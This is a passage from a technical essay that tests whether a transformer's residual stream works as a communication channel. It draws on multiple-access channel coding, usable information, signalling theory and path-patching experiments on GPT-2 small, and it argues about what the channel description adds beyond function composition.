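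$$H(Y) = \tfrac14\cdot 2 + \tfrac12\cdot 1 + \tfrac14\cdot 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits.}$$

The senders chose two bits and the receiver learned one and a half. No other choice of independent inputs does better.

The senders can remove the ambiguity by agreeing in advance which sequences each of them may use. Balogh, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Uniquely Decodable Codes in Binary Adder Channels*, give an example from the mathematician Bernt Lindström that takes two uses of the channel. One sender keeps to 01, 10 and 11, and the other to 00 and 11. The receiver adds them digit by digit:

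| | Second sender: 00 | Second sender: 11 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First sender: 01 | 01 | 12 |
| First sender: 10 | 10 | 21 |
| First sender: 11 | 11 | 22 |

All six sums differ, so the receiver can always work out what both senders transmitted. Six possibilities over two uses of the channel give about 1.29 bits per use. Balogh and colleagues constructed longer codes that reach 1.3184, the best known rate for error-free codes. Getting closer to 1.5 requires accepting a small chance of error.

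Information can still be transmitted when outputs are added together, but each sender can transmit less as the number of senders grows. With eight senders, the upper limit is 2.54 bits per use in total, or about a third of a bit each. The receiver must also know the code beforehand. In a transformer, the trained read weights would have to supply that knowledge, since a component has no other source of information about how earlier ones write.

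### When the receiver doesn't need to know who sent what

Part of the objection is that the sum doesn't show which component wrote which part. Engineers have designed systems that work without this information. *Unsourced Multiple Access* (2024) describes a scheme in which all the devices use the same code, and the receiver recovers a set of messages that it can't match to their senders. In *Unsourced Random Access*, Andreev, Rybin and Frolov (2025) consider up to 500 devices that each send 100 bits within the same 30,000 uses of a noisy channel. Their example of a suitable device is a fire sensor, which has to report where the fire is but not which sensor noticed it. A device that needs to identify itself can include its name in the message.

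In other cases, the receiver needs only the total. *A Survey on Over-the-Air Computation* (2022) covers radio systems in which devices transmit at the same time so that interference, which normally hinders communication, adds their signals together. The receiver then doesn't have to collect the numbers one by one and add them itself. *Degrees of Freedom of Over-the-Air Computation over a MIMO Gaussian Network* (2026) studies two receivers that need the same sum.

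The unembedding, the last read in a transformer, needs only the sum of the components' writes, each of which raises some logits and lowers others. If the layers only refined the prediction, losing the individual writes would not matter. But this defence also weakens the channel description, because a stream that adds up the components' effects on the logits is doing part of the network's computation and is no longer merely a medium.

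By Shannon's standard, a sum can serve as a channel for many senders at once. Whether any two components use it as one depends on whether their weights form a working code. The residual stream also doesn't fully match Shannon's scheme, because a neuron applies a function to a dot product and doesn't have to reconstruct a message. The theory of shared channels usually assumes independent senders, but what layer 7 writes depends on what layer 2 wrote. Such dependence can be useful, since two coordinated senders could make the sums 0, 1 and 2 equally likely, which would raise the information in the sum to $\log_2 3$, about 1.58 bits.

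### Picking one sender out of the sum

Code-division radio, which older mobile phone networks used, is a closer match to the residual stream than the adder channel. Each sender $k$ has its own fixed sequence of numbers $a_k$ and multiplies the sequence by the value $b_k$ that it wants to send. The receiver gets the sum of all these products plus noise $z$. To pick out the first sender, it takes the dot product with that sender's sequence:

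$$a_1\cdot y = b_1\,\lVert a_1\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\neq 1} b_k\,(a_1\cdot a_k) + a_1\cdot z .$$

If the sequences are perpendicular to one another, the middle term vanishes and the receiver gets $b_1$, disturbed only by the noise.

MLP neurons write to and read from the stream in the same way, so the same formula gives a later neuron's input. The stream's coordinates replace the radio signal's time slots, and rounding errors are the only noise. Normalisation scales all senders up or down together.

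As Andreev and colleagues point out, there can be only as many perpendicular sequences as a sequence has entries. Beyond that number, the senders interfere with one another, and the total rate depends heavily on how the receiver handles the interference. If it treats all other senders as noise, the total rate for senders of equal power levels off at about 0.72 bits per use as senders are added. If it decodes all the messages jointly, the total keeps growing with the number of senders, but this can require too much computation. Decoding the strongest sender, subtracting its signal, and moving on to the next requires less computation than joint decoding and still improves on treating the other senders as noise.

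A single dot product is a crude receiver. A whole layer, with thousands of neurons reading the same vector, could in principle do better, and so could several layers in sequence. Neurons that read something from the stream and write its negative would have much the same effect as decoding a signal and then subtracting it, although their weights alone don't show that this is their purpose.

### When every write can be recovered

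A much stricter standard is that a reader could recover every write exactly, whatever the components happened to write. Linear algebra gives the condition for this. Suppose component $k$ can write anywhere in a subspace $S_k$. If there are vectors $v_k$ in these subspaces, not all zero, with $v_1 + v_2 + \dots + v_n = 0$, then adding each $v_k$ to the corresponding write changes the writes but not the sum, so no reader could detect the difference. If there are no such vectors, the subspaces are linearly independent, and for each component there is a fixed matrix that extracts its write from the stream. The subspaces don't have to be perpendicular, but their dimensions must add up to no more than the stream's width:

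$$\dim S_1 + \dim S_2 + \dots + \dim S_n \le d .$$

In GPT-2 small, the first attention layer alone uses up this allowance, since its twelve heads each write in 64 dimensions, and 12 × 64 = 768. The whole model has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons. Counting one dimension for each neuron, together they write in 46,080 dimensions, 60 times the width of the stream, so the residual stream fails this standard.

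Individual outputs may be easier to recover from their sum if only a few components write at any one time. In Andreev and colleagues' radio problem, the receiver uses 30,000 measurements to identify which few hundred of $2^{100}$ possible messages the devices sent. They treat this as compressed sensing, the recovery of a vector with few nonzero entries from a small number of measurements.

The same reasoning applies to neurons. If at most $k$ neurons are active, two different sets of them can't produce the same sum as long as any $2k$ write directions are linearly independent, which is possible only if $2k \le 768$. So in principle, up to 384 active neurons out of 36,864 could be identified from GPT-2 small's stream, together with their exact outputs. But finding the right set near that limit would take an enormous search, which no component carries out. The assumption that only a few writers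 are active is also only roughly true. GPT-2's neurons give small negative outputs when their input is below zero, so they rarely switch off completely, and an attention head always writes some average of its values.

### How much random directions overlap

A reader that simply takes a dot product along one writer's direction will pick up something from the others. For two random directions in $d$ dimensions, the average squared overlap is exactly $1/d$, and Wang shows that the same figure holds for heads, neurons and embeddings alike. At $d = 768$ the typical overlap is $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. A single other write of the same size as the one the reader is tuned to therefore hardly matters. But the overlaps accumulate, and because they have random signs, they grow with the square root of the number of writes:

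$$\text{typical interference} \approx \sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{100}{768}} \approx 0.36 .$$

A reader should receive 1 when its writer is active and 0 otherwise, but with 100 other writes, the value it receives is typically off by 0.36. The table gives the chance of an error for a neuron that responds whenever its input is above 0.5, assuming the interference follows a normal distribution.

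| Other writes of equal size | Typical interference | Chance of an error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.11 | 1 in 170,000 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 1 in 175 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 1 in 12 |
| 300 | 0.63 | 1 in 5 |

If 30 of the 36,864 neurons are active at a time and all are active equally often, any particular one is active about once in 1,230 cases. Even with an error rate of 1 in 175, the reader's false alarms would then outnumber its correct responses by about seven to one. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the reader would miss the writer more often.

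Wang compares the stream to a wide radio band that carries millions of nearly interference-free channels simultaneously. The calculation supports that number of available directions, but not that many in use at once. With random directions in 768 dimensions, a few dozen equal writes are enough to cause problems for a simple reader. The same number of writes interferes less in a wider model. At GPT-3's width of 12,288, 100 other writes cause typical interference of only 0.09. Training can also arrange the directions better than chance would, and a later section covers how they are arranged in trained models.

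### Copying instead of adding

Some networks avoid the problem by keeping earlier outputs separate. In a DenseNet, each layer within a block receives unaltered copies of the outputs of all earlier layers in that block, joined end to end, so the position of a number in the input shows which layer produced it. *Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016), which introduced this design, contrasts it with the ResNet and suggests that summation might impede the flow of information.

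If GPT-2 small concatenated its 25 vectors instead of adding them, the final vector would have 19,200 entries instead of 768, and every read matrix would have to grow accordingly.

The contrast between copying and adding is smaller than it seems, however. A linear read of joined vectors gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} R_0 & R_1 & \cdots & R_n \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_0 \\ w_1 \\ \vdots \\ w_n \end{pmatrix} = R_0 w_0 + R_1 w_1 + \dots + R_n w_n ,$$

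which is also a sum. So a reader that starts with a linear projection mixes its senders in both designs. What it gains from joining is a separate read matrix for each sender, where the residual stream forces it to use the same matrix for all of them. (A DenseNet layer also applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry before it mixes them.)

Adding outputs together can even preserve each one exactly. If one component writes $(a, 0, 0)$, the next $(0, b, 0)$ and the last $(0, 0, c)$, their sum is $(a, b, c)$. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of transformers with weights set by hand, relies on this. Each coordinate of the stream gets its value exactly once, and every later layer can read it, so the network resembles a simple program that assigns each variable once. Such a network transmits outputs as literally as a DenseNet does, using only sums. Addition therefore doesn't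 prevent transmission in itself, but a trained model has too many components writing to the stream to give each its own coordinates.

### What an unlimited reader could work out

In another sense, the sum loses nothing. The 18,432 dimensions of alternative writes exist only if the components can write any vector. But in a real network, the text determines every write, so most of these alternatives never occur.

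*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different texts almost never give the same final vector at the last token. Every step of a transformer with smooth activation functions is an analytic function of the weights (roughly, one that a power series describes). The distance between the final vectors of two texts is therefore analytic too, so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with probability zero. It isn't zero for all weights, because some weights give the two texts different vectors. Nikolaou and colleagues also show that gradient descent from a random start doesn't lead into the probability-zero set. They ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two texts with the same vector.

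A reader with unlimited computing power could therefore work out the text from the stream, run the network on it, and compute every write. Reconstructing the text is feasible in practice with the vectors for all positions. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered 97.5% of ten-token texts exactly from the last layer of GPT-2 small. Their method runs the model at each of up to 2,000 optimisation steps per token, and took 27.5 seconds per token on one graphics processor. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm took 0.65 seconds and made no errors on a sample of 100 texts.

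The proof treats the stream's values as exact real numbers, and Nikolaou and colleagues list rounding to a coarse grid as an exception. This exception applies even to GPT-2 at 16 bits per coordinate. A vector of width 768 then has $2^{12{,}288}$ possible values, but there are about $2^{15{,}992}$ texts of 1,024 tokens. Some texts must therefore share a vector, though nobody is likely to find a pair by chance.

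This result answers the claim that infinitely many sets of writes could add up to the same vector, but it doesn't support the channel description. The reconstruction involves running the whole network again, which no attention head or neuron can do. It would also work for a network that replaced its vector at every layer instead of adding to it, as long as each text still produced a different vector.

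### Information that a limited reader can use

The usual measure of transmission in Shannon's theory is mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It has the same problem. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that in a network without randomness and with strictly increasing activation functions, the mutual information between the input and any layer is infinite if the input is continuous. If the input comes from a finite set, the mutual information equals the information in the input, whatever the weights are. In both cases, mutual information can't show that one layer passes on more than another.

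A single neuron's input, given to unlimited precision, can also identify the entire text. A random read direction fails to distinguish two texts only if it is perpendicular to the difference between their vectors, and with finitely many texts the chance of this is zero. By this measure, nearly every neuron receives everything that every earlier component wrote.

Researchers often avoided the problem by sorting each neuron's output into a few bins before computing the mutual information. This gives finite values that change during training, but *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) warn that these values can reflect how tightly the vectors cluster rather than a loss of information. Another approach is to limit the information by design. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) trains image transformers with a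 limit on how much information attention can write to the stream. Only attention moves information between image patches, so the limit applies specifically to communication between them. But this approach requires training a new model, so it doesn't help measure an existing one.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed the measure instead. Their example is an encrypted message. It contains all the information in the original, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, but it is useless to an ordinary reader. They define information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the reader is able to use. If $f[x](y)$ is the probability that method $f$ assigns to the outcome $y$ after seeing $x$, then

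$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X) = \inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X),$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the reader sees nothing. The usable information is how much the best available method improves when the reader gets to see $x$. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, this is Shannon's mutual information again. If it contains only linear predictions with a fixed normal error, it comes down to $R^2$, the share of the variance that a linear regression explains, multiplied by the total variance.

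Processing a signal can increase the usable information it carries about something else, as decryption does, but it can never increase the Shannon mutual information between them. An early layer can therefore give later layers access to information that was already in the embeddings but that they could not read. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which a vector contains a lot of information about a quantity, but in a form so nonlinear that a linear reader can extract very little of it.

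For example, suppose A always writes a whole number and B always writes a fraction between 0 and 1, both along the same direction. A reader that can round down can recover A's 3 and B's 0.14 from a sum of 3.14. A linear reader can't separate them, because it can only multiply the sum by a constant. Each component in a transformer begins with a linear read, so it makes sense to start with what a linear read can extract.

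There is a neat limit on this. Suppose $N$ neurons write to the stream and their outputs are uncorrelated. For each neuron, let $R^2$ be the share of the variance in its output that the best linear read of the stream explains. If the columns of $W$ are the neurons' write vectors, each scaled by the standard deviation of that neuron's output, and the columns span the stream, these shares are the diagonal entries of

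$$W^{\top}(WW^{\top})^{-1}W .$$

This is a projection matrix, so its diagonal entries add up to its rank, $d$. The shares therefore add up to the width of the stream, however training arranges the directions. For the neurons of GPT-2 small, the average share is 768/36,864, or about 2%, so a linear reader could recover little about a typical neuron if all the neurons wrote independently. Real neurons are correlated, which can raise this figure.

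The limit holds even if only ten neurons are active at a time, because $R^2$ does not depend on how many are active. Yet the table above shows that a dot product followed by a threshold would then detect an active neuron with very few errors. The stream therefore transmits a lot to a component that applies a threshold, which is closer to what an MLP neuron does, but very little to a purely linear one.

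The summation objection is much weaker if we consider usable information, which measures what a realistic reader can extract from the sum rather than whether the separate terms survive. But later components may not use what a reader could extract. For example, a linear probe might predict A's output perfectly from the stream even though no later component reads along that direction.

### Signals, cues and interference

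The remaining standard concerns what the receiver does with a signal. Shannon set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem. The philosopher David Lewis addressed meaning in *Convention* (1969), using the example of Paul Revere, who watched a church tower for lanterns. One lantern meant the British were coming by land and two meant by sea, but the reverse would have worked equally well. The lanterns were a signal because the man in the tower had a rule for hanging them, Revere had a rule for responding, and the two rules together produced the result both men wanted.

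Brian Skyrms argued in *Signals* (2010) that the two sides don't need to understand anything for this to work, because trial-and-error learning or natural selection can make their rules match. That is why bacteria can signal to one another. In *Animal Signals* (2003), John Maynard Smith and David Harper distinguished signals from cues. A signal evolved because it changes the receiver's behaviour, and the receiver's response evolved too. A cue also changes behaviour but didn't evolve to do so. For example, mosquitoes find people by the carbon dioxide in their breath, but breathing out didn't evolve to attract mosquitoes.

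By this standard, A transmits something to a later component if changing A's write changes what that component does, and if A's way of writing and the other's way of reading took shape because of this effect. Joint training can supply the shaping. Let $h = W_{\text{in}}x$ be the reader's input, leaving normalisation aside, and let $\delta$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h$. Then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{\text{in}}} = \delta\,x^{\top} = \sum_k \delta\,w_k^{\top}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_A} = W_{\text{in}}^{\top}\,\delta + \text{terms from other routes}.$$

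During training, the adjustment to the reader's weights depends on A's write, and the adjustment to A's write depends on the reader's weights. Every part of the network trains on the same loss, so A and the reader share an objective, which makes this the easiest kind of case in Lewis's theory.

This standard excludes the imaginary write $u$ from the start of the section. No part of the network produces $u$, so nobody can change it while leaving everything else in place, and training never adjusted anything to produce it. The standard also separates messages from interference. B's interference with the first neuron in the four-dimensional example is a real causal effect, but an accidental one. Finally, an untrained transformer with random weights has no signals by this standard. It has the same additive stream, and each write affects the layers that follow, but no component has adapted to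 any other.

The standard is hard to apply because the sum in the first formula runs over all writers. Training therefore adapts the reader to everything in the stream at once, and every two directly connected components have some influence on each other's weights. So the joint training of A and the reader is no evidence that A sends the reader anything in particular. Showing that it does requires an experiment that changes only what the reader receives from A, as path patching does, and some reason to think that the effect helps the network and isn't a side effect.

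The reader does respond only to the sum, as objected, so two sets of writes with the same sum would have exactly the same effect on it. The same is true of the listener's ear and the radio receiver. This means only that a message can fail to get through when other writes happen to imitate or cancel it. Transmission requires the reader's response to depend on the writer often enough to be useful, but not under every combination of other writes.

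### The parallel dispute about the brain

Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about whether neurons "encode" what an animal perceives. Romain Brette criticized the idea in *Is Coding a Relevant Metaphor for the Brain?* (2019). An experimenter shows an animal various stimuli, finds that a neuron's firing rate varies with one of their properties, and concludes that the neuron encodes it. Brette objected that the relation between firing and stimulus depends on details of the experiment that the firing rate doesn't convey. The experimenter knows those details and can decode the signal, but the rest of the brain may not be able to. He also argued that a firing rate is a quantity an observer calculates, whereas neurons act on one another through individual spikes in a system full of loops. In his view, a chain from stimulus to code to decoder misrepresents that system.

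The journal published the paper with replies from other researchers. In one reply, David Barack and Andrew Jaegle argued that Brette had misdescribed the causal claims involved in coding. They held that it is coherent, and often essential, to break a system into parts and assign each a role, even if the parts interact in complicated ways. Some of Brette's concerns were not new. In *Is Neuroimaging Measuring Information in the Brain?* (2016), Lee de-Wit and colleagues had used Shannon's scheme to point out that when researchers decode brain scans, the receiver is the researcher, which leaves open whether other parts of the brain can read the same signal.

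Brette's objections apply unevenly to transformers. Within one pass through the network, information goes only from earlier layers to later ones, so the argument about loops is much weaker. (A model that generates text reads its own output only when it moves on to the next token.) Later layers also act on the stream vector itself, not on a summary such as an average firing rate. Most importantly, researchers can look up every read matrix in the model, while the weights of a living brain's connections are mostly unknown. Researchers can therefore check whether a later component can read a given direction, and then change what it receives.

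The worry about experimental details largely applies here too. A researcher who finds a direction in the stream that tracks whether film reviews are positive or negative knows that all the texts were film reviews, but later layers have to work with every kind of text. In legal documents, the same direction might track something else, and a component that reads it would respond to that too.

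## Does the channel description say anything that function composition does not?

The channel description and function composition give the same output for every input and the same stream vector after every layer. Recording a network's behaviour, or its state from layer to layer, therefore can't provide evidence for one description over the other.

Two different networks can compute the same function by different means, and examining their internals then distinguishes them. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a network with loops and a chain without loops that respond identically at a fixed delay. Tests on inputs and outputs could never distinguish them, but recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right network after about 17 trials. The channel and function composition descriptions, however, both apply to the same transformer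 and fit every number in it. The channel description can still be useful if it divides the network more finely and that division leads to experiments whose results are not guaranteed in advance.

### Any function fits the additive form

Addition alone contributes nothing. For any function $f$ that turns a stream vector into another vector of the same width,

$$f(x) = x + \big(f(x) - x\big),$$

and the bracket then counts as the layer's write. A layer that flips the sign of the whole stream writes $-2x$. A layer that discards its input and puts a fixed vector $c$ in its place writes $c - x$. He and colleagues used this identity when they proposed the ResNet in 2015. They expected that a stack of layers could approximate a function in either form, and that the forms would differ in how easy they are to learn.

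Adding up over many layers doesn't help. The state of a plain network after eight layers of equal width is

$$x^{(8)} = x^{(0)} + \big(x^{(1)} - x^{(0)}\big) + \big(x^{(2)} - x^{(1)}\big) + \dots + \big(x^{(8)} - x^{(7)}\big),$$

which is as exact as the sum for a transformer. Each layer "writes" the negative of everything before it plus something new, so all the terms cancel except the last state. A later layer's input still splits into one share per writer, even though the share from layer 2 stopped mattering when layer 3 overwrote it.

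If the channel description says more than function composition does, the extra content comes from what transformers add and how they read it. An addition in the code isn't enough, because a programmer could make a plain network compute $f(x) - x$ and then add $x$ back without changing what the network computes.

### What rules out the trivial cases

One such fact is that heads and neurons read and write in few dimensions. A head in GPT-2 small takes its values from 64 of the stream's 768 dimensions. With its attention weights held fixed, nothing in the other 704 affects what it writes, so it can't write $-2x$ for every stream vector $x$. A general linear map from the stream to itself has 589,824 free parameters, while one of rank 64 has 94,208. A neuron responds to only one direction and writes along only one.

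The architecture prevents a single head or neuron, but not a whole MLP block, from wiping the stream. GPT-2's activation function satisfies $g(z) - g(-z) = z$, so two neurons with opposite read directions and opposite write directions can together pass a number through unchanged. With 768 such pairs, half its neurons, an MLP block could write any linear function of its normalised input, including one that nearly cancels the stream.

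Whether blocks change the stream this much depends on how large their writes are. Writing $-2x$ takes a vector twice as long as the stream, and replacing the stream with a perpendicular vector of the same length takes one about 1.4 times as long. Much shorter writes would leave most of the stream as it was. He et al. found that the layers of their trained ResNets generally had small outputs, but this is a result of training and might not hold in each new kind of model. Even a write a twentieth as long as the stream is enough to erase a message of that length that takes up a few dimensions.

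The layers of a transformer also share one set of coordinates. In a chain of layers without skip connections, one can rotate any layer's output as long as the next layer undoes the rotation, so it is meaningless to ask whether layers 3 and 9 use the same direction. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) shows that skip connections remove this freedom. Each layer's output is added to the stream that bypasses it, so a rotation chosen for the first layer has to apply to all the others. To let each layer have its own rotation again, van Nierop had to put an extra rotation matrix on each skip connection. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that fewer changes of coordinates are possible in models that keep their normalisation gains as separate parameters. If no two coordinates have the same gains throughout the model, the only rotations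 and reflections left are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs, in the same way at every depth.

Scale works similarly. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, points out that for any choice of one positive factor per layer, some network computes the same function with its stream multiplied at each layer by that layer's factor. Such a network needs a multiplier on each skip connection, which a standard transformer doesn't have. Mazaheri still bases no claim on a measurement that this rescaling would change, which is a sensible precaution when comparing magnitudes at different depths.

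Because layers share the same coordinates, we can ask whether a vector written in layer 2 is still present in layer 9. But two layers may use the same direction for different purposes. The tuned lens needs a separate correction at each layer, which suggests that this sometimes happens.

### From a chain to a graph

The 24 attention and MLP sublayers of GPT-2 small have 23 links if treated as a chain. In the additive form, each sublayer reads the outputs of all earlier ones, which makes $24 \times 23 / 2 = 276$ pairs, 253 of which skip at least one sublayer. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) states the rule that where the network computes $f(a+b)$, the graph has one arrow from $a$ to $f$ and another from $b$ to $f$.

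The graph contains everything in the chain, since adding up the writes gives the state after each layer. The reverse isn't true, because the state doesn't determine the writes. Liang and colleagues therefore treat the writes as more informative to observe than the state.

The number of links depends on how finely one divides the model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives every token position its own copy of each component, so its graphs grow with the length of the text. The table shows how the count rises for GPT-2 small.

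| What counts as a link | Number in GPT-2 small |
| --- | --- |
| Neighbouring sublayers in a chain | 23 |
| Any earlier and later sublayer | 276 |
| The same with separate heads, plus the embedding and the output | 11,611 |
| The same with separate query, key and value inputs | 32,491 |
| The same with separate token positions, for sentences of about 15 to 20 words | about 590,000 |
| Any two MLP neurons in different layers | about 623 million |

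A larger model doesn't necessarily have more links. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) counts about 10,000 in Pythia-1b and 81,000 in Pythia-410m, which has fewer parameters but more layers and heads. CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million, too many for a method that tests links one by one, according to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024).

### Changing one link at a time

The extra arrows add something only if they can be tested separately. Path patching does this by changing component A's write for one later component and leaving it unchanged for the rest. The usual experiment, activation patching, replaces A's write with the one from a run on another text, and every later component receives the change. As *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains, this can't show whether A affects a later component C directly or only through another component, B.

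Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced the method to study how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In their account, certain late heads, the name movers, copy a name into the prediction. Somewhat earlier heads, called S-inhibition heads, write information about the repeated name, and the name movers' queries use it to avoid "John". To test the link from one S-inhibition head, A, to the query of one name mover, they proceed as follows:

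1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, and record what every head writes in each.
2. Run the original sentence again, holding every head at its recorded write except A, which gets its write from the other version.
3. Record the query that the name mover would compute from the resulting stream.
4. Run the original sentence a last time, changing only the name mover's query to the one from step 3. Everything after it responds normally.
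5. Compare the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" with its preference in the unaltered run.

In unaltered runs, the logit of the correct name is on average 3.56 higher than the logit of the repeated name. If the link matters, this gap should shrink in the altered runs. Wang and colleagues average the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences.

Holding the other heads in step 2 blocks every route from A to the query that passes through another head. The MLP blocks respond freely, so a route through one of them still counts as direct. In a stricter version that holds the MLP blocks too, the query changes, apart from normalisation, by exactly

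$$W_Q\,(w_A' - w_A),$$

where $w_A$ and $w_A'$ are A's writes for the two sentences.

In the earlier four-dimensional example, suppose A writes (0, 1, 0, 0) on another text instead of (0, 2, 0, 0). If only the first neuron gets the new write, its input falls from 2.5 to 1.5, while the second neuron's input stays at 2. The two neurons then read different streams, (1, 1.5, 1, 0) and (1, 2.5, 1, 0).

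This experiment is undefined in a chain, which has only one vector between layers. Changing $x^{(8)}$ changes both what layer 9's components read and what the skip connection carries to later layers. No choice of $x^{(8)}$ would affect only one reader, either. An MLP block in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons that read 768 dimensions. As long as the read directions of the other 3,071 span the stream, which they almost certainly do, any change to the vector alters the input of at least one of them.

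Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes through a network. They write out the whole computation and give each route its own copy of the input. If $F_1$ and $F_2$ stand for what two layers write, the result is

$$x_0 + F_1(x_1) + F_2\big(x_2 + F_1(x_3)\big).$$

In normal operation, all four copies are the same text. To test the claim that the second layer doesn't use what the first layer writes, we replace only $x_3$ with a different text and check whether the output changes. Each additional layer doubles the number of routes, so 24 sublayers have 16,777,216 routes, compared with one in a chain.

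One can run the same experiment on a plain network by writing each layer as $x + (f(x) - x)$, but the results would be misleading. Suppose one changes layer 2's write for layer 9 only. Layer 9's input changes, which suggests a direct link, but the real network has no such link because layer 3 had already overwritten that write. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues discuss a similar case in residual networks, where a layer learns to erase part of its input. The route through the layer and the route around it each have an effect when tested alone, but the effects cancel when the routes are tested together. The researchers recommend using the same replacement text for all the routes under test so that the cancellation shows up.

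Path patching shows how a component that reads the stream responds to one term in the sum, but not whether that term is still in the stream or another component has cancelled it. When a plain network is written as a sum, every layer cancels everything before it, whereas in a transformer the amount of cancellation has to be measured.

### Who wrote what

The division of a layer's output into writes is partly a matter of convention. Attention weights add up to one, so if a head's values all include the same constant, its write includes a constant too, whatever the text. Because the writes of heads in the same layer are added together, one can move this constant from one head to another without changing the model's output. According to the documentation of the *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module in TransformerLens, an interpretability library, it "doesn't matter which head" has the constant.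 By default, the library moves these constants out of the heads and into a single vector for the layer.

If A and B in the example are heads in the same layer, moving the constant (0, 1, 0, 0) from A to B gives these figures for the first neuron:

| | Before the move | After the move |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's write | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| B's write | (0, 0.5, 1, 0) | (0, 1.5, 1, 0) |
| A's share of the neuron's input | 2 | 1 |
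| B's share of the neuron's input | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Neuron's input | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Drop in input if A writes nothing | 2 | 1 |
| Drop in input if A's write comes from a text where it was 0.8 smaller | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Before the move, A seems to be the main source of the neuron's input, and afterwards B does, even though the model is the same. Only the neuron's total input and the last row are facts about the model, since they don't depend on whether the constant is assigned to A or B. In the last row, the constant is in A's write for both texts, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Path patching uses such differences and gives the same answer before and after the move, as does replacing a write with its average. Replacing a write with zero gives different answers. Wang and colleagues avoided zero for a related reason, calling it "an arbitrary value" because later components may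 rely on a head's average output as if it were a fixed offset.

One can move more than constants. If two heads have the same attention pattern, only the sum of their $W_{OV}$ matrices matters, so one can divide that sum between them in any way that their limited ranks allow. In models with full layer normalisation, each reader subtracts the mean of the stream's coordinates, so a component can add the same number to every coordinate without affecting any reader. Moving a constant between layers is harder because the components in between would need new offsets, and even these wouldn't compensate exactly, since normalisation depends on the length of the stream vector.

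Theorists sometimes avoid these problems with a "disentangled" stream, which keeps the layers' outputs side by side, as a DenseNet does. According to *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the stream's width must then grow like $H^L$ for $H$ heads in each of $L$ layers. With 12 heads in each of 12 layers, $H^L$ is about 9 trillion.

Researchers also choose how large the parts are, and this choice can affect whether a model appears to use the same parts for different examples of a task. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a program that tests links automatically, but the user has to specify the graph first. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, looked for the parts of five language models that matter most for each of six tasks. When they used heads and MLP blocks as parts,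 a median of 88.6% of the important parts for one example were also important for at least half of the task's other examples. With single neurons, the median was 3.9%. However, disabling the neurons chosen for one task hurt that task far more than disabling the neurons chosen for another. This was hardly true of heads and MLP blocks.

Even with a fixed graph, several circuits may explain the same behaviour. Chen and colleagues found two sets of links in GPT-2 small, of 1,158 and 1,289 links, that share only 96 links. Each set completes the Mary-and-John sentences perfectly when every other link is set to zero. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) likewise reports several circuits that reproduce one network's behaviour without error. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues explain that this can happen when the output is a majority vote over many identical components, since any majority of them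 gives the right result. This is a good reason not to speak of "the" circuit for a task. The effect of a single link is still definite, as measured by path patching on the intact model, once the graph and the replacement text are fixed.

"Head A wrote this" is best understood to mean that A's write differs in a particular way between this text and another, such as one in which no name occurs twice. Moving constants between components can't make that claim false, because it doesn't change the difference. But a claim about A's whole write, such as its length or direction, holds only for one way of assigning those constants to components.

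### Predictions that addition alone does not give

Function composition is compatible with any result in the table below, whereas the channel description holds only if most of the predictions there are correct. Elhage and colleagues stated or implied several of these predictions in 2021.

Some results that would support the channel description would also support other views. If layers only refine a guess, a network should also cope with a missing layer, so finding that it does wouldn't favour the channel description over the refinement view. Widening the stream also enlarges the read and write matrices, which tends to help anyway, so a fair test has to keep the total number of parameters the same.

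| Prediction | What it needs besides addition | What would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Components in distant layers have direct links | A separate link for each writer and reader | Path patching between distant layers has no effect, and early layers influence late ones only through the layers in between |
| A message takes up few dimensions | Reads and writes of low rank | Exchanging the few directions that a reader uses between two texts does nothing, and only exchanging most of the stream does |
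| A write persists until something removes it | Coordinates shared across depth, and writes that don't overwrite the stream | A linear read that recovers the write just after its layer usually fails a few layers later |
| The network tolerates a missing layer | Writes that are small beside the stream | Removing almost any middle layer ruins the output, as it would in a plain chain |
| A wider stream helps | More writers than the stream has room for | Extra width doesn't lower the loss when the number of parameters stays the same |

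## Do later components read what particular earlier components wrote?

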